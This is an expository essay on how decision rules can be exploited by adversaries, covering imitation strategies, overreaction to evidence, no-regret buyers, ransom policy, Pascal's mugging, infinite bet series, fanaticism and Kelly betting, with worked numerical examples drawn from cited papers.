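Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2013), in *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?*, prove exactly when such a limit exists. They study symmetric games, in which both players have the same actions and payoffs, and call a rule "essentially unbeatable" if no opponent's total lead can exceed the largest possible lead from a single round. Tit-for-tat meets this standard if and only if each action can be assigned a fixed score so that the opponent's lead from any round equals the score of her action minus the score of the tit-for-tat player's action.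 In the example, defecting scores 5 and cooperating scores 0.

If the opponent plays x₁, x₂, and so on up to xₙ, and the tit-for-tat player starts with y₁, her total lead is:

[f(x₁) − f(y₁)] + [f(x₂) − f(x₁)] + … + [f(xₙ) − f(xₙ₋₁)] = f(xₙ) − f(y₁)

Any advantage she gains in one round disappears in the next, when he copies her, so the difference that remains is no bigger than what she could have gained in one round. Games with this property are called exact potential games. They include every symmetric game with two actions, along with standard models of price competition and contributions to public goods.

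With three actions, a tit-for-tat player's losses can be unlimited. In one of Duersch and colleagues' examples, action C beats B by 10 points and A by 1, and A beats B by 1. The opponent plays A, B and C in a repeating cycle, and the tit-for-tat player copies each action one round later. The opponent loses a point by playing A against C, loses another by playing B against A, and wins 10 by playing C against B. She therefore gains 8 points every three rounds for as long as the game lasts.

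A player who copied the opponent only after she had done better would lose at most 10 points in this game. Once he reached C he would stay there, since nothing beats it. But in rock-paper-scissors the same player can lose every round. If he starts with rock, she plays paper. He copies her paper, so she plays scissors, and so on. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2010), in *Unbeatable Imitation*, prove that in games with a finite number of actions, an opponent can beat this rule without limit if and only if the game contains a group of actions in which each one loses to another in the group.

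The research began with an experiment in which people played a market game against computers that followed different learning rules. On average, the people easily beat every program except the one that imitated the more successful player. *Unbeatable imitation of a friend* (2025) proves that adding exploration can make imitation unbeatable in some games where an opponent could otherwise beat it.

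A player can stay close to an opponent's score and still do badly. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other. Each gets 3 points if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 4, and if neither does, both get 0. Suppose the opponent drives straight once while the imitator swerves, and he then copies her because her move scored more. If she keeps driving straight, neither ever scores again. The imitator stays only 3 points behind, but he would have earned 1 point each round by swerving.

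### Overreacting to evidence

The way someone responds to evidence is also a policy, and here too the size of the possible loss depends on the kind of mistake. *The Perils of Overreaction* (von Beringe and Whitmeyer, 2024) studies a person who sees private evidence and an adversary who hasn't seen it but knows how the person responds to evidence. Both have the same prior probabilities. After the person sees the evidence, the adversary offers a set of bets, and the person takes whichever seems best, or none.

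Suppose a drug has a 50% chance of working, and a bettor privately reads a report on it. Good and bad reports are equally likely. The correct probability that the drug works is 60% after a good report and 40% after a bad one. A bettor who overreacts puts it at 80% or 20% instead.

A bookmaker now offers a bet that pays $3 if the drug works and costs $7 if it fails. After a good report, the overreacting bettor expects to gain $1 and accepts. At the correct probability of 60%, the bet loses $1 on average. He refuses after a bad report, so the offer costs him 50 cents on average across both reports. If the bookmaker multiplies the stakes by a million, the bet still looks good to the bettor only after a good report, and his average loss is $500,000. The bookmaker can raise the stakes without limit.

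An underreacting bettor might move only to 55% after a good report and 45% after a bad one. He too can make a losing bet. If the bookmaker offers him a bet that pays $5.80 if the drug fails and loses $4.20 if it works, he will accept after a good report because he expects to gain 30 cents, though the true expected value is a loss of 20 cents. But he will also accept after a bad report, when the bet's true expected value is a gain of $1.80. On average, he gains 80 cents from the bookmaker's offer.

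This happens because an underreacting person's belief lies between the prior and the correct belief. If a bet looks good to him but is really bad, it also looks good at the prior. He refuses a bet that looks good at the prior only when the evidence counts against it, and since he gives evidence too little weight, he is right to refuse. His gains from the bet therefore outweigh his losses. Von Beringe and Whitmeyer prove that this holds for any set of bets the adversary offers, so an underreacting person never does worse on average than he would by refusing every bet.

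He can still miss good bets. After a good report, he would turn down the opposite side of the bookmaker's last offer, even though it is worth 20 cents. Von Beringe and Whitmeyer suggest that safety may explain why people in experiments usually react too little when the odds are clear. But they note that investors, households and professional forecasters often overreact to news.

The protection depends on the bettor having the right prior and the adversary having no better information than the bettor, and either condition may not hold in practice. A bettor with a wrong prior may overreact to one of the reports even if he updates correctly, so caution about new evidence doesn't make a bad prior safe. In the company problem, the owner knew exactly what the company was worth, and a buyer who gave too little weight to the owner's acceptance would still lose money. The loss can be unlimited only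 if the bettor can make bets of any size.

### Learning from past averages

An adversary can also mislead a person who relies on experience by controlling what that person experiences. Many learning rules aim for low regret, the gap between what someone got and what the best choice would have given. A rule is called "no-regret" if the average gap, compared with the best fixed choice, shrinks towards zero over time. This does not guarantee protection against exploitation.

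*Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) considers a seller who offers one item per round to a buyer who learns in this way. The item is worth $0.25 to the buyer in half of the rounds, $0.50 in a quarter and $1 in a quarter, for an average of $0.50. At a fixed price, the seller can earn at most $0.25 per round, or $300 over 1,200 rounds.

The seller can do better by giving the item away for the first 600 rounds and charging $1 afterwards. The buyer has to choose between a high bid, which always wins the item, and a bid of zero, which never does. For each value that the item might have, he makes whichever bid has paid better so far:

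- When the item is worth $1, he always bids high, because he never pays more than it is worth.
- When it is worth $0.50, the gains from the free rounds last until the final round, so he keeps bidding high even though he now loses $0.50 each time.
- When it is worth $0.25, he loses $0.75 each time, and his past gains run out after round 800.

The seller therefore earns $200 from rounds 601 to 800, when the buyer always pays, and another $200 from the last 400 rounds, when he pays half the time, for a total of $400 instead of $300. With a larger range of bids and carefully timed prices, the seller can take almost all of the $600 that the items are worth on average. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extended this result to auctions with several such buyers.

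The buyer has followed his rule. In the rounds when the item was worth $0.50, his net gain was zero, the same as if he had never bid, so he has no regret compared with either fixed bid. Braverman and colleagues point out that when the price rose, he had no way to know that it would stay high and that he should stop bidding.

Never bidding more than the item is worth reduces the damage but doesn't remove it. A simple scheme with falling prices would earn the seller $350 from a buyer who followed that rule. A better learning rule compares the buyer's results with what he would have got by bidding as if the item were worth less. In the example, he would have done better in the $0.50 rounds by copying what he did in the $0.25 rounds and stopping after round 800. Over a long series of sales, the seller can earn hardly more than the original $300 from a buyer who learns this way.

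The trader faces a similar risk from a counterparty who deals honestly for years and then cheats on one large order. A long record of honest dealing is good evidence of honesty only if a cheat would gain less from the next deal than the record cost to build.

### Paying ransom

Ransom demands clearly show how paying can save money in a single case but cost more as a policy. Suppose criminals lock a company's files and demand $100,000 to release them, while rebuilding the files would cost $500,000. If the criminals keep their word, paying saves $400,000 each time. But criminals prefer victims who pay. If a company known for paying receives one demand a year, and one known for refusing receives one every ten years, then a policy of paying costs an average of $100,000 a year and a policy of refusing costs $50,000.

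Whether the company should refuse to pay depends on how strongly criminals respond to the policy. A refused demand does five times as much damage here as a paid one, so a policy of refusing reduces total damage only if it cuts the number of demands by more than a factor of five. If it cut them by half, the company should pay. A policy that criminals don't know about won't reduce the number of demands at all.

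Governments face the same question about kidnappers, and it is hard to answer from records of past kidnappings. Countries don't make concessions at random, and those that pay may have more citizens kidnapped only because more of them are in dangerous places. Outsiders may also wrongly count a government that pays in secret among those that refuse.

Even a large increase in kidnappings might not justify refusing to pay. Suppose a government's concessions would raise the number of kidnappings by 80%. By the company's arithmetic, the government should refuse only if a refused demand did less than 1.8 times as much harm as a paid one. That condition is hard to meet when the harm is a hostage's death, though a full comparison would have to include whatever the kidnappers do with the money.

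### Commitments on both sides

A policy of refusing to pay ransoms deters kidnappers only if they believe it, and once a demand arrives, the hostage's family has a strong reason to abandon the policy. The family is in the same position as Gustafsson's candidate at the third offer. They may wish they were known for never paying, but now they would rather pay. A law against ransom payments could take that choice away, but it would also make them bear the full consequences of refusal whenever a kidnapper hadn't heard of the law, didn't believe anyone would enforce it, or had a motive other than money.

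Kidnappers can commit themselves too. A group that always carries out its threats may gain nothing from killing a particular hostage, but its reputation makes later victims more likely to pay. If those asked to pay have committed to refusing, the group gets no ransom but still kills the hostage.

Some writers on decision theory call this problem a commitment race. Each side wants to commit before learning what the other has done, because a side that learns the other is already committed usually does best to give way. Optimists reply that threats stop being worthwhile once enough people refuse to give in to them, and that laws and ideas of fairness keep most such conflicts under control. Sceptics answer that the same reasoning can lead aggressors to commit to rejecting fair compromises, so a rule that works against flexible opponents may fail against stubborn ones.

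The game of chicken gives a rough measure of how the value of committing depends on how many opponents have already committed. Suppose that a share q of opponents have committed to driving straight and the rest always swerve. A driver who commits to going straight gets 4 points against each opponent who swerves and 0 against each committed one, an average of 4(1 − q). A driver who always swerves gets 3 and 1 respectively, an average of 3(1 − q) + q. Committing therefore scores higher only if fewer than half of opponents have already committed. Drivers who all face a share below one half have the same reason to commit, and if they all do so at once, they all score 0.

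## Offers that promise vast payoffs at tiny probabilities

The cheats in earlier examples had to prepare before they could steal, such as by buying false papers for $2,000 or dealing honestly for years. An adversary can skip this preparation if his target sets no limit on how good or bad an outcome can be, because he can overcome any doubt by promising more.

### Pascal's mugging

In *Pascal's Mugging*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless he gets it. The arrows are a notation for enormous numbers. 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of about 7.6 trillion 3s, each raised to the power of the next, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger.

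The threat is almost certainly a lie, but the threatened harm is large enough to outweigh how unlikely it is. Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor, halves the probability of a hypothesis for each extra bit in the shortest computer program that describes it. A story that takes 1,000 more bits to describe is therefore about 10³⁰¹ times less likely. But adding a fourth arrow to the number of victims takes only a few bits and multiplies that number by far more than 10³⁰¹.

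Some readers replied that the stranger might just as easily kill the people after being paid, so the two possibilities cancel. This works only if the two probabilities are exactly equal. If paying makes the deaths even slightly less likely, that difference multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3 outweighs everything else in the calculation.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turned the threat into an offer. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back ten times its value the next day. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger would keep his word at about 1 in 1,000, so the mugger raises the promise to 2,000 times. Pascal answers that the mugger is much less likely to deliver that much money, since he probably doesn't have it.

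This time, before naming a reward, the mugger claims to have magic powers and asks how likely he is to keep any promise, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶. The mugger then offers him 10¹⁸ extra days of happy life. Pascal values every happy day equally, and his wallet is worth one such day to him. The offer is therefore worth 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ = 100 happy days, which is more than the wallet is worth, so he hands it over.

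The trick works on anyone whose utilities have no upper limit and who gives the mugger some fixed chance p of keeping any promise. If the wallet is worth c, the mugger needs to promise a payoff worth more than c/p. Diminishing returns to wealth, as in Bernoulli's logarithmic utility, don't prevent this. Someone with $10,000 and logarithmic utility loses about 0.001 units by giving up $10. If they think the mugger has a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of keeping his promise, he must promise to multiply their wealth by a number with more than four trillion digits, but he can write a larger number in five characters, as 3↑↑↑3.

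Correcting for selection doesn't stop the mugger either. If a reputation for paying attracts a million times as many liars, Pascal should divide his probability that the offer is real by a million, but the mugger can simply promise a million times as much.

A single mugging costs Pascal only his wallet, but the same reasoning applies the next day. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) includes a sequel to Bostrom's dialogue in which a friend warns Pascal that a whole gang preys on people like him. Pascal is delighted, because more muggers mean more expected utility.

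The harm can also be much greater than the loss of a wallet. In *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, Kosonen (2022) imagines Satan offering Pascal a deal. Satan will flip a coin every fifty years for a billion years. Each time it lands tails, everyone on Earth will suffer excruciating pain until the next flip. If it ever lands heads, he will create a thousand googolplex happy planets, a googolplex being 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros. The chance of at least one head in all 20 million flips is one in a googolplex. Pascal accepts. Satan then admits that the odds are even worse but offers a larger reward, and Pascal accepts again.

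Kosonen uses the example to challenge a common defence of maximising expected value, which is that the average result over many trials will almost certainly be close to the expected one. Here, 20 million trials are far too few for that, and refusing is almost certain to be the better policy.

### A sure loss from an infinite series of good bets

The mugger has an advantage because he knows he is lying. The philosopher Vann McGee devised a series of bets in 1999 that guarantees a loss even though the bookmaker is honest and everyone knows the odds. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, tell the story with Bill Gates as the bettor. A man named Ivan will toss a fair coin until it lands tails, and Gates can accept any of these bets:

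| Bet | Gates loses | Gates wins | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 if tails never comes | $3 if tails first comes on toss 1 | $1.50 |
| 2 | $4 if tails first comes on toss 1 | $9 if on toss 2 | 25 cents |
| 3 | $10 if tails first comes on toss 2 | $21 if on toss 3 | 12.5 cents |
| 4 | $22 if tails first comes on toss 3 | $45 if on toss 4 | 6.25 cents |

Every bet in this endless series has a positive expected value, and these values add up to $2. Yet if Gates accepts all the bets, he is certain to lose $1. For example, if the first tails comes on toss 3, he wins $21 on bet 3 and loses $22 on bet 4, and the other bets are void.

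The reason is easier to see if Gates stops after ten bets. He then has a 511 in 512 chance of losing $1 and a 1 in 1,024 chance of winning $3,069, and otherwise he breaks even. His expected gain is just under $2, and it depends on the $3,069 prize because he comes out ahead only if he wins it. Each further bet roughly doubles the prize and halves the chance of winning it. If the series never stops, there is no last bet and so no prize.

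The standard way to prevent this is to require rational people to have bounded utilities, so that at some point doubling the stakes stops doubling their value. Arntzenius and colleagues think Gates can escape without bounded utilities. They compare him with Eve, to whom Satan offers an apple cut into infinitely many pieces. She can eat any finite number without penalty, but if she takes infinitely many, she must leave the Garden. Adding one piece never turns a finite number into an infinite one, so she is better off taking any given piece, whatever she does with the others. But if she applies this reasoning to every piece, she takes them all and has to leave.

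If Eve decides about all the pieces at once, she should compare whole patterns of choices and pick one in which she takes a large but finite number of pieces. No number is best, because one more would always be better. Gates can likewise accept the first ten bets, or the first thousand, and ignore the rest.

If the choices come one at a time, the outcome depends on whether Eve can bind herself to stop. If she can't, and is sure that taking one piece won't affect her later choices, Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that she should take each piece, and that she will lose the Garden without ever choosing irrationally. The binding has to be completely reliable, because with even a one-in-ten-million chance of giving in at each later piece, independent of the others, she would almost certainly take infinitely many.

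Gustafsson resists this conclusion, because it would mean that even people who maximize expected utility are open to money pumps. In his version, an exploiter offers the agent a series of trades, each of which gives the agent more money. The agent can refuse at any point and keep the gains so far, but an agent who accepts every trade must give everything back and pay a little extra.

Rationality can't require the agent to accept every trade. If it did, the agent could look ahead from the first offer and see that accepting it leads to a loss, while refusing it does not. It would then be rational to refuse, which contradicts the requirement to accept.

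The proof assumes that a refusal ends the series. Eve can turn down one piece and still be offered all the others, so she doesn't face a choice between everything and nothing, and the proof doesn't cover her case. Gustafsson also leaves open where the agent should stop. He leans towards refusing at once, since any later stopping point would be arbitrary and the agent would have a reason to go past it. But someone who wants to make money can accept an arbitrary limit if they can keep to it.

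### Planning for one's own mistakes

Choosing a policy in advance doesn't protect Pascal if he expects to judge each mugger's honesty correctly. The best policy is then to pay whenever the expected value is positive, which is what he would have done anyway. Russell considers what changes if Pascal expects to make mistakes. At these odds, a small error in the estimated probability can greatly change the expected value. A promise of 10¹⁸ days is worth 100 days if the chance of honesty is 10⁻¹⁶, but only a tenth of a day if it is 10⁻¹⁹.

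In Russell's simplest model, there are two equally common types of mugger. One type has a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest and the other a 10⁻²⁰ chance. Pascal can't tell them apart, and his guess is as likely to be right as wrong. Whichever he guesses, the true average chance of honesty is:

½ × 10⁻¹⁶ + ½ × 10⁻²⁰ = 5.0005 × 10⁻¹⁷

The mugger asks for Pascal's estimate and then promises enough to make the offer look worth 1.5 days.

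| Pascal's estimate | Days promised | Value by that estimate | Value when planning ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ | 1.5 | about 7,501 |

Since the wallet is worth one day, Pascal should plan to refuse after a high estimate, even though the offer will look good to him then. After a low estimate he should plan to accept, because he has probably underestimated the mugger and the promise will be 10,000 times larger. He would therefore refuse muggers who seem relatively honest and accept offers from those who seem especially dishonest.

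Even when the estimate is high, the correction only halves the offer's value. The original mugger's offer looked worth 100 days, so it would still be worth about 50, and Pascal should still plan to accept it.

Pascal objects that if his estimates are worthless, he should ignore them and use the average for everyone. He would then accept any promise above about 2 × 10¹⁶ days. His friend replies that real people can judge strangers to some extent, so they should adjust their beliefs, though they may adjust them by the wrong amount.

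Russell also considers errors that are equally likely to make an estimate ten times too high or ten times too low. On average, such errors produce an overestimate. For instance, the average of 10⁻¹⁶, 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻¹⁴ is 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁵, nearly four times the middle value.

Pascal should sometimes raise his estimates instead. Suppose muggers' true chances of being honest follow a bell curve on a scale of powers of ten, centred on 10⁻¹⁶ with a standard deviation of two powers. Half of all muggers have a chance below 10⁻¹⁶, but the few who are much more believable raise the average to about 4 × 10⁻¹². If Pascal's errors have a standard deviation of three powers of ten, he should correct an estimate of 10⁻¹² upwards, to about 2.6 × 10⁻¹². Russell's draft gives a large discount for this case, but its stated assumptions imply this increase.

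Correcting for either kind of error multiplies the estimate by some finite number. This changes how large the mugger's promise has to be, but Russell accepts that some promise will always be large enough.

### Putting a limit on utility

If utility has an upper limit, the mugger cannot keep making his offer more attractive by promising more. If no outcome could be worth more than a million happy days to Pascal, he should keep his wallet whenever the chance that the mugger is honest is below one in a million. To resist threats as well, he also needs a limit on how bad an outcome can be.

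Kosonen points out that a very high limit doesn't solve the problem. If Pascal's limit were 10²⁰ days, he would still accept the original offer of 10¹⁸ days.

A low limit on utility also creates problems. Arntzenius and colleagues describe a man, Methuselah, who would give up a sure dollar for any chance of a longer life, however small, if the extra life was long enough. His preferences seem consistent, but no bounded utility function can represent them. A limit is also harder to defend when other people's lives are at stake. The ten-billionth person saved gains as much from living as the first, but a bounded utility function eventually gives extra lives almost no weight. Kosonen argues that if the value of a population is the sum of its members' well-being, a decision rule with bounded utilities can favour a gamble that is better for no one and worse for some.

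### Ignoring small probabilities

Pascal could instead treat any sufficiently small probability as zero. D'Alembert and Buffon proposed this in the eighteenth century, and Bradley Monton and Nicholas Smith have defended versions of it more recently. Smith's version is weaker because it permits people to ignore small probabilities but doesn't require them to. *In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) notes that, on Smith's preferred reading, the cut-off for a gamble with finitely many outcomes is lower than the probability of its least likely outcome. The mugger's offer has only two outcomes, so that version wouldn't let Pascal ignore the small chance of the payoff.

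Pascal keeps his wallet if he ignores every probability below a fixed cut-off, but the same rule lets a different adversary exploit him by offering a small payment for a tiny chance of a vast loss. Suppose a trader ignores every chance below one in a million. A stranger offers $10 in return for a one-in-two-million chance of taking $1 trillion from the trader. The expected loss is $500,000, but the trader ignores the chance of losing and accepts the $10.

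A cut-off also makes money pumps possible, because it violates the independence axiom. Suppose a man ignores chances below one in a million and otherwise cares only about his average winnings. He holds a ticket with a one-in-ten chance of paying $1,000. An exploiter offers to swap the $1,000 for a two-in-a-million chance of $1 billion if the ticket wins. The man can pay $20 before the draw to cancel this offer.

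If the ticket won, he would take the swap, because its expected value is $2,000. But before the draw, the swap gives him only a two-in-ten-million chance of $1 billion, which he ignores. Because he expects to take the swap if the ticket wins, he considers his ticket worthless. He therefore pays the $20, though he could have kept the original ticket for nothing by refusing both offers. Like Gustafsson's job candidate, he could avoid this loss by binding himself in advance. Kosonen calls the money pump for independence a difficult challenge for anyone who wants to discount small probabilities.

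### Ignoring outlandish possibilities

The mugger's story may be easy to dismiss because it is so strange. In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek compares two requests for pocket change. In Mugger, a shifty man promises to cast a spell that will save a quadrillion people in another dimension. In Moonshot, a warlord promises to release medicine for millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn a week from now. Kaczmarek would pay the warlord but not the shifty man, even if the two offers had the same expected value.

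He first considers ignoring outcomes that would require large changes to one's picture of the world, such as new laws of nature. This rule can fail when one is unsure which picture is correct. Suppose a device will destroy the world if one theory of physics is true and do nothing if an equally likely rival theory is true. The disaster is so far-fetched under the rival that its average far-fetchedness across both theories could still exceed the cut-off for ignoring it. The rule would then ignore a 50% chance of destroying the world, though nobody should turn on such a device.

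He therefore lets people ignore an outcome only if they assign a tiny total probability to all the theories under which it could happen. Snow in Los Angeles is unlikely but fits everything people know about the weather, whereas magic from another dimension would overturn almost everything they believe.

Kaczmarek admits that this doesn't make anyone immune to exploitation. The warlord could be lying and keep the medicine even if it snowed. But her victim can ignore any promise that exceeds what a person could realistically deliver.

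The rule still needs a minimum level of belief below which a theory can be ignored. An adversary could exploit a buyer who follows the rule, as the stranger exploited the trader, by selling a device that is harmless under every well-supported theory but disastrous under one the buyer barely believes. The rule would let the buyer ignore that danger however large it was, so it works better as a reason to ignore strange promises than strange risks.

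### Making larger promises less believable

Before the mugger claimed to have magic powers, Pascal gave the good answer that he was less likely to get 20,000 livres than 100. If the probability he assigned to a promise always fell at least in proportion to the promise's size, no promise could be worth more than a fixed amount to him. For example, if he never assigned more than a 1/(2u) chance to receiving u days, every promise would be worth at most half a day and he would keep his wallet. The mugger gets the wallet by persuading him to name one probability for promises of every size.

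The economist Robin Hanson suggested a reason why belief should fall that fast, according to an article on the forum LessWrong. If someone can decide the fate of 3↑↑↑↑3 people who have no such power in return, only about one person in 3↑↑↑↑3 can be in that position. The chance of being that person should therefore shrink as fast as the number of people at stake grows.

Hanson's argument works better against Yudkowsky's threat than against Bostrom's offer, because Bostrom's mugger promises a very long life to one man and affects nobody else. According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, Yudkowsky objected that the penalty might apply even to claims that are probable enough to take seriously. If someone really could save 10³⁰ people, their claim would still start with a probability of one in 10³⁰. Evidence that made it 10²⁰ times more likely would raise that to only one in 10 billion.

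Making complicated stories less likely is too weak a defense. *Pascal's Muggle*, a later post by Yudkowsky, points out that it is easy to describe situations whose size grows much faster than their complexity. Peter de Blanc proved a more damaging result: if someone gives every computable hypothesis a positive probability, and their utilities for what they might experience have no upper limit, the expected utility of every act can be undefined. Expected utility then gives them no reason either to pay the mugger or to refuse.

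### Accepting the verdict

Wilkinson defends fanaticism, the principle that for any positive probability, however tiny, and any modest benefit, some finite benefit is large enough that a gamble with that probability of getting it is better than getting the modest benefit for certain. His main case is a $2,000 donation that can either prevent one death from malaria for certain or fund research with a tiny chance of creating infinitely many happy lives. He argues that the alternatives to fanaticism are worse than accepting it.

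A chain of small steps shows the appeal of accepting such offers. A 99% chance of saving ten lives seems better than saving one for certain, and a 98.01% chance of saving 100 seems better still. If each step multiplies the lives by ten and cuts the probability by 1% of its current level, the probability is below 10⁻¹⁶ after 3,666 steps. Anyone who rejects the final gamble must either find a step where the larger number of lives doesn't make up for the slightly lower chance, or deny that "better than" is transitive. Denying transitivity allows cyclic preferences, which expose the person who holds them to a money pump.

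Wilkinson lists other problems with rejecting fanaticism. People who reject it would have to either judge gambles with the same structure inconsistently or be absurdly sensitive to small differences in probability. Their choices would depend on distant events they can't affect, and they might have to make judgments they know they would reverse if they learned more.

He also doubts that reluctance to accept such gambles is good evidence against them, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one study, people asked to decide as jurors were just as willing to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one-in-100 chance of error as with a one-in-a-million chance. That is a reason to distrust a quick reaction to the final gamble, but it doesn't show that the gamble is worth taking.

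Accepting fanaticism doesn't settle whether to pay the mugger. The principle applies to gambles whose probabilities are known, and the mugger's offer may not be one. Wilkinson suggests that someone who maximizes expected value could refuse if their decision rule took better account of strategic behaviour, though he calls this speculation and has no concrete proposal.

We can judge a policy of paying muggers by what honest muggers would deliver rather than by what liars promise. Suppose one in 10²⁰ of the muggers who would approach a known payer is honest, and the honest ones deliver 10¹⁸ days on average. The payer then gives up a full day per mugger to gain an average of a hundredth of a day, so the policy loses. A liar who doubles his promise changes neither amount. Paying only for very large promises wouldn't help either, because liars would make those promises too.

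The calculation works only if the average payoff from honest muggers is finite, and with unlimited utilities it may not be. For example, if the chance that an honest mugger can deliver at least u days falls only in proportion to 1/u, the average is infinite, and no number of liars makes the policy a bad one.

Strategic refusal also requires someone who is making the offer. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *alternate approaches to pascal's mugging* argues that the mugger hardly matters, since anyone vulnerable to him could think of the same possibilities alone. The donor choosing between malaria prevention and speculative research also faces no mugger. Nobody has exaggerated a promise to get the $2,000, so a policy against liars gives the donor no reason to prefer either option.

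## Rare opponents who can cause ruin

An opponent who can take enough to ruin his target can make a good bet unwise, even if he doesn't promise or threaten anything infinite. A black-swan encounter is a meeting with a rare opponent of this kind who is absent from past experience. People usually judge a risk by what has happened so far, but a rare opponent will be missing from most records even if he exists.

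### What a clean record can rule out

If one counterparty in 1,000 is hostile, the trader has a 61% chance of completing 500 trades without meeting one (0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61). If three in 1,000 were hostile, accepting every offer would lose about $5 per trade on average, but the trader would still have a 22% chance of 500 clean trades. A clean record is therefore less than three times as likely in the profitable market as in the losing one.

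The trader needs about 1,500 clean trades in a row to be 95% confident of making money. If the share of hostile counterparties were at the break-even level of one in 501, a run that long would have only about a 5% chance of happening. If a hostile counterparty could take $5 million instead of $5,000, the break-even share would be about one in 500,000, and the trader would need about 1.5 million clean trades.

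For a gain g and a much larger loss L, the number of trades required is roughly 3L/g, so by the time the record alone justifies accepting, the trader has already earned about three times the possible loss. Until then, the trader needs another reason to accept, such as knowledge of the people in the market.

These figures assume that each counterparty is an independent draw. Suppose instead that hostile people work in gangs of 50 who approach the trader one after another, and that a gang appears once every 25,000 trades on average. The hostile share is still 0.2%, about the break-even level, but the trader now has a 94% chance of 1,500 clean trades. Such a record is therefore very weak evidence that there are no gangs, though it would have been strong evidence against independent cheats.

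A patient adversary makes the trader's record even weaker evidence. If hostile counterparties behave honestly on every order below $50,000, the trader's smaller orders will all go well, no matter how many counterparties are hostile. Even a million successful small trades would then provide no evidence about a $50,000 order, though they would still be a good guide to the next small order as long as the adversaries keep waiting.

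### Ruin from repeated good bets

Even when the odds are known, a series of good bets can end in ruin. Suppose someone with $100 can bet repeatedly on an event with a 60% chance of happening. A win doubles the stake and a loss takes all of it. Staking everything multiplies expected wealth by 1.2 each round, so after ten rounds it is $619. But the bettor has a 99.4% chance of ending with nothing, and a 0.6% chance of winning all ten rounds and ending with $102,400.

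Hsieh and Barmish (2017), in *On Kelly Betting*, point out that maximizing expected wealth recommends the largest permitted stake on any even-money bet with the slightest edge. In 1956, John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, proposed maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth instead. If the bettor stakes a fraction f of current wealth at even money, wins with probability p and loses with probability q, the expected growth in log wealth each round is:

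p × log(1 + f) + q × log(1 − f)

This is highest when f = p − q, which here is 20%. The table shows how $100 changes over 100 rounds at different stakes. The typical result is the median, which comes from 60 wins and 40 losses.

| Share of wealth staked each round | Average result | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $724 | $450 |
| 20% (Kelly) | $5,050 | $749 |
| 40% | $220,000 | $78 |
| 50% | $1.4 million | $3 |
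| 100% | $8.3 billion | $0 |

Raising the stake always raises the average outcome, but a few extremely lucky runs account for a growing share of it. Someone who stakes half their wealth each round never loses everything in a single bet, but will typically lose almost everything over time.

In the long run, a Kelly bettor almost certainly ends up richer than anyone who keeps to a different stake. *Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling* (2016) states that, with probability one, the ratio of the Kelly bettor's wealth to the other person's grows without limit.

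The economists Paul Samuelson and Robert Merton rejected this as a reason to follow Kelly. According to *Best Portfolio Management Strategies For Synthetic and Real Assets* (2019), they called the use of his rule a "fallacy". They thought that people should maximize their expected utility, which the Kelly stake does only if their utility is logarithmic. Someone who values every dollar equally considers the size of a win as well as its probability, so a 0.6% chance of $102,400 can be worth more to them than a likely $122. Someone with a utility of −1/wealth, which is more cautious than logarithmic utility, should stake only about 10% of their wealth.

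*Growth Optimal Investment and Pricing of Derivatives* replies that the rival strategy in Samuelson and Merton's examples has a higher expected utility because of outcomes whose probability shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on. People who follow it will almost surely end up with less utility, by their own measure, than if they had used Kelly's rule. The paper also concedes that economic decisions often have short horizons. After ten rounds, the Kelly bettor in the example has a 37% chance of holding less than the original $100.

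The reply shows what will almost certainly happen, but it doesn't show that people should ignore unlikely outcomes, so it doesn't answer Samuelson's objection. Both sides agree, though, that people whose utility is logarithmic or more cautious, a group that includes many real bettors, should never stake everything on a bet they might lose.

Kelly's rule also takes the odds as given. *Optimal sports betting strategies in practice* (2021) describes the assumptions behind its long-run advantage as impossible to meet in practice. The Kelly stake is p − q/b, where p is the chance of winning, q is the chance of losing, and b is the gain per dollar at risk. The trader risks $5,000 to gain $10, so b is 0.002. If one counterparty in 1,000 is hostile, the trader should risk 49.9% of their wealth, so they need about $10,000 before accepting an offer. At 1.5 in 1,000, the stake falls to about 25% and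 the wealth needed rises to about $20,000. At two in 1,000, the trader should refuse. A small rise in the hostile share, which an adversary may be able to cause, can therefore make a prudent stake reckless.

### Fat tails and the precautionary principle

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue that repeatedly taking a small risk of ruin makes ruin nearly certain. Taking a one-in-10,000 risk once may seem reasonable, but the same reasoning supports taking it again. After 10,000 such risks, the chance of ruin is 63%, and after 50,000 it is over 99%. They conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable.

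That conclusion holds only if the risk doesn't shrink too quickly over time. A trader who starts with $5,000, saves all the profits and trades forever has only about an 18% chance of going broke, because each clean trade adds $10 to the reserves. Starting with $10,000 lowers the chance to about 5%. But if hostile counterparties can take everything the trader owns, saving doesn't help, and the chance of surviving is 37% after 1,000 trades and under 1% after 5,000. Taleb and colleagues' warning therefore fits an adversary whose takings grow with the target's wealth much better than one who can only take a fixed amount.

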